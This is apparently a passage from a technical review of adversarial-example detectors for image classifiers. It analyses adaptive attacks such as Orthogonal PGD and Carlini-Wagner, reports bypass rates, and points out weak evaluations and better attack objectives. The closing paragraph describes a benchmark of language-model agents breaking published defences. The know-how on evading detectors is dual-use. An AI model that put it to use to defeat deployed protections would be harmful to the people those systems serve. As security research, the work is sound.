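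They also tested BEYOND against Orthogonal PGD, which Bryniarski and colleagues designed to attack detectors. Each step of the attack aims either to fool the classifier or to evade the detector, and leaves out any change that would affect the other goal. They measured robust accuracy, which counts rejected adversarial images as successes. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.01, or about 2.6 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, BEYOND's robust accuracy was 88% at a 5% false-positive rate. At a limit of 8/255, it was 13.8%. This was better than four older detectors, which scored zero at that limit, but the attack still succeeded on most images.

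He and colleagues raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 94.5% by combining BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier. This figure is hard to accept because the same paper reports only 81% to 84% for four such combinations under AutoAttack, which doesn't try to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can still submit AutoAttack's examples, so a strong adaptive attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. The 94.5% therefore comes from a weak search for adversarial examples, unless the tests used different networks or settings.

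Kaul and colleagues' adaptive attacker knows everything about the prime-rounding detector except the secret bits. The attack averages over many guesses for the bits and solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \ell(F(x'), y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[C(x', x; b)\big]$$

The loss ℓ rises as the classifier's prediction moves away from the correct label y. The penalty C rises as the altered image's features move away from the original's in both spaces. The detector's accuracy under this attack was 84% to 90% across three datasets.

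Keeping the bits secret is reasonable, since a defender can guard them like a password. The attack's objective is less convincing because its penalty tries to preserve the same kind of features that the classifier uses to compute the label, so the attack has to change the label while preserving the features that determine it. The attack would do better to imitate a natural image of the wrong class, an approach that defeated the detector in *The Odds are Odd*. The published formulation also sets no distortion limit beyond the legal range of pixel values.

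The response-profile detector had an AUROC of 78.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.4% on STL-10 against a Carlini-Wagner attack that took the detector into account. Four older detectors scored between 65% and 76% under attacks aimed at them, including 69.9% on CIFAR-10 for one based on Mahalanobis distance. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier study, a simplified version of the Mahalanobis detector fell to 0.55% on CIFAR-10 under a direct PGD attack. The detectors protected different networks in the two studies, but the large difference suggests that the attack in the response-profile study was too weak to show how well any of the five detectors resist attack.

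### How the verifier learns

The verifier study has the most informative adaptive tests of the group. The attacks include the detector in their objective, nearly all of them fool the classifier, and the study reports true positives at a 1% false-positive rate. Let f be the classifier, a ResNet-18, and g the verifier. For a training image with label y, Vashagh and Razavi-Far choose a wrong class r and look for a nearby image u that approximately solves

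$$\min_{u}\;\; \ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\,G(u, r)$$

Minimising ℓ(f(u), r) moves the classifier's prediction towards the wrong class r, while minimising −ℓ(g(u), y) moves the verifier's prediction away from the correct class y. G measures how far the classifier's inner activations are from the signature of class r, the study's term for the activations typical of natural images of that class. The search takes seven PGD steps and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The verifier is then trained to give u its correct label while keeping its predictions on natural images close to the classifier's.

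This is adversarial training used to build a detector, and it accounts for nearly all of the verifier's resistance. In one comparison, removing it lowered the AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 81.7% to 1.0%. The signatures made detection slightly worse, with an AUROC of 79.1% for the full verifier and 83.2% for one trained without them, but they helped the verifier label natural CIFAR-10 images more accurately.

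Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 successful targeted examples for each attack and measured the bypass rate, the share of these examples that the detector accepted. They set the thresholds to flag about 5% of natural images and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Dataset | Bypass, PGD (L∞ limit 8/255) | Bypass, Carlini-Wagner style (L2 limit 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
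| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Two other L∞ attacks, which were not used to train the verifier, had almost the same bypass rates as PGD. The L2 attack on CIFAR-10 evaded the verifier much more often than the AUROC of 64.5% suggests. At a threshold that flags 5% of natural images, the verifier caught only 2.7% of these adversarial examples, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of images at random. The verifier must have scored most of them as more suspicious than a typical natural image but less suspicious than the natural images it flagged.

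Part of the problem is that the verifier is less accurate than the classifier. On the same natural CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was right 93.4% of the time and the verifier 85.7%. They disagree on at least 7.7% of images, but the detector is allowed to reject only about 5%, so it has to accept some images that the verifier would label differently. An attacker can exploit this tolerance, because an adversarial image passes if the verifier gives the wrong class enough probability, even if it gives another class more.

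Even against PGD, the protection is modest. If 57% of successful adversarial examples pass the detector and nearly every attack on the classifier succeeds, the classifier and detector together withstand the attack on about 40% of CIFAR-10 images. He et al. list adversarially trained classifiers that have similar accuracy on natural images and keep 62% to 66% accuracy under AutoAttack without a detector. Those networks are much larger than a ResNet-18, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but a defender who can replace the classifier may get more protection by using one of them.

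### Whether size explains the L2 results

The L2 attack got past the verifier far more often than PGD on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but less often on STL-10. Image size is a likely reason. If all n pixel values change by ε, the L2 norm of the change is ε√n, so PGD's limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a larger L2 norm on a larger image. The L2 attack's limit was 3.0 on all three datasets.

| Image size | Pixel values | Largest L2 norm within 8/255 | L2 limit of 3.0, spread evenly | Estimated strength of the L2 attack relative to L∞ |
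|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 13.8 brightness steps | 2.2 |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 3.48 | 6.9 steps | 1.1 |
| 96×96 | 27,648 | 5.22 | 4.6 steps | 0.7 |

The last column is calculated assuming that the detector's score is linear near the image and that the entries of its gradient are normally distributed. A change within an L∞ limit of ε can then shift the score by up to about 0.8ε√n times the gradient's L2 norm, and a change within an L2 limit of r can shift it by up to r times that norm.

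On 32×32 images, every change within 8/255 also has an L2 norm below 3.0, so the L2 attacker can use any example that PGD could find, as well as many with larger changes that the verifier was not trained on. A perfect L2 search would therefore evade the verifier at least as often as PGD does. The estimate that the L2 attack is 2.2 times as strong is consistent with the jump from 57% to 96%.

For STL-10, the answer depends on whether Vashagh and Razavi-Far shrank the photographs, which they don't state. They probably didn't use 32×32 images, because the detector took 1.4 milliseconds per image on STL-10 and 0.36 on CIFAR-10. The ratio of 3.9 is close to the fourfold increase in pixels from 32×32 to 64×64, but 96×96 is also possible because processors often take less time per pixel on larger images. At either size, the L2 limit is smaller than the largest norm used to train the verifier.

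At 96×96, size alone could explain why fewer L2 examples got through. At 64×64, the two attacks should be about equally strong, so the drop from 51% to 38% would need another cause. For example, the L2 search may have been too short, or the verifier may resist concentrated changes better than evenly spread ones. An attacker can switch nine pixel values from black to white under an L2 limit of 3.0, which is impossible under an L∞ limit of 8/255.

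Running the attack at several L2 limits would largely show how much of the difference in bypass rates comes from perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, an L2 limit of about 1.4 should match the strength of the L∞ attack under the linear estimate. If the bypass rate at that limit were close to 57%, perturbation size would explain most of the difference. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also describe an L2 PGD attack, whose limit was also 3.0, but give no results for it.

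### A fixed limit is not a minimum

The L2 attack on the verifier uses a loss similar to that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the test doesn't measure minimum distortion. It counts any successful example whose perturbation has a norm of up to 3.0, and the study doesn't report how large the perturbations were. That limit is about nine times the 2016 average distortion for random targets on CIFAR-10 (0.33) and nearly three times the distortion needed to evade the dropout detector in 2017 (1.1).

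A bypass rate of 95.6% could therefore describe two very different detectors. If a typical attack needs a distance of 0.3 to fool the classifier and 0.4 to fool the verifier as well, the verifier adds almost no protection. If fooling both takes a distance of 2.5, the attack changes the image by about 11 brightness steps per value, which people may well notice. Searching for the smallest perturbation that fools both networks, or plotting the bypass rate against distance, would distinguish these cases.

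### Independent and automated tests

None of these detectors appears to have passed an adaptive test by an independent group. The detectors' own developers ran all the adaptive tests described here, including those on USAD, the 2026 detector that examines sets of images. The 2026 detectors are too new for the lack of a published break to be evidence of robustness.

Kaul and colleagues retested two older detectors with attacks that were not designed to evade them. On CIFAR-10, BEYOND had an AUROC of 72% against PGD and 54% against Square, a random search, while He and colleagues had reported 99% for both. Kaul and colleagues wrote their own version of BEYOND because they found no public code, although the conference version of the BEYOND paper (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a project page. The reimplementation may explain the lower results, and the networks and attack settings also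 differed. Another detector in the comparison, which appears to be the one based on the expected perturbation score, had an AUROC of 94% to 99% across six attacks on CIFAR-10, none of which was the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Detectors that work well against Carlini-Wagner examples may also do worse against newer attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that current methods less reliably detect M3D and Diff-PGD, which use generative models to make more natural-looking changes.

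Researchers have automated parts of the testing. AutoAttack needs no manual tuning, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far used its results as starting points for 80 further PGD steps that took the verifier into account. Orthogonal PGD handles the trade-off between fooling a classifier and fooling a detector if the detector has useful gradients. Researchers still have to find an objective that exploits the detector's weakness, and the adaptive test of prime rounding did not use one.

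AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini and others released in 2025, measures whether language models can break published defences by themselves. The model receives a defence's description and code and must produce adversarial examples that defeat it. The first agents broke most of the simplified exercises but only a minority of the real research defences. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.
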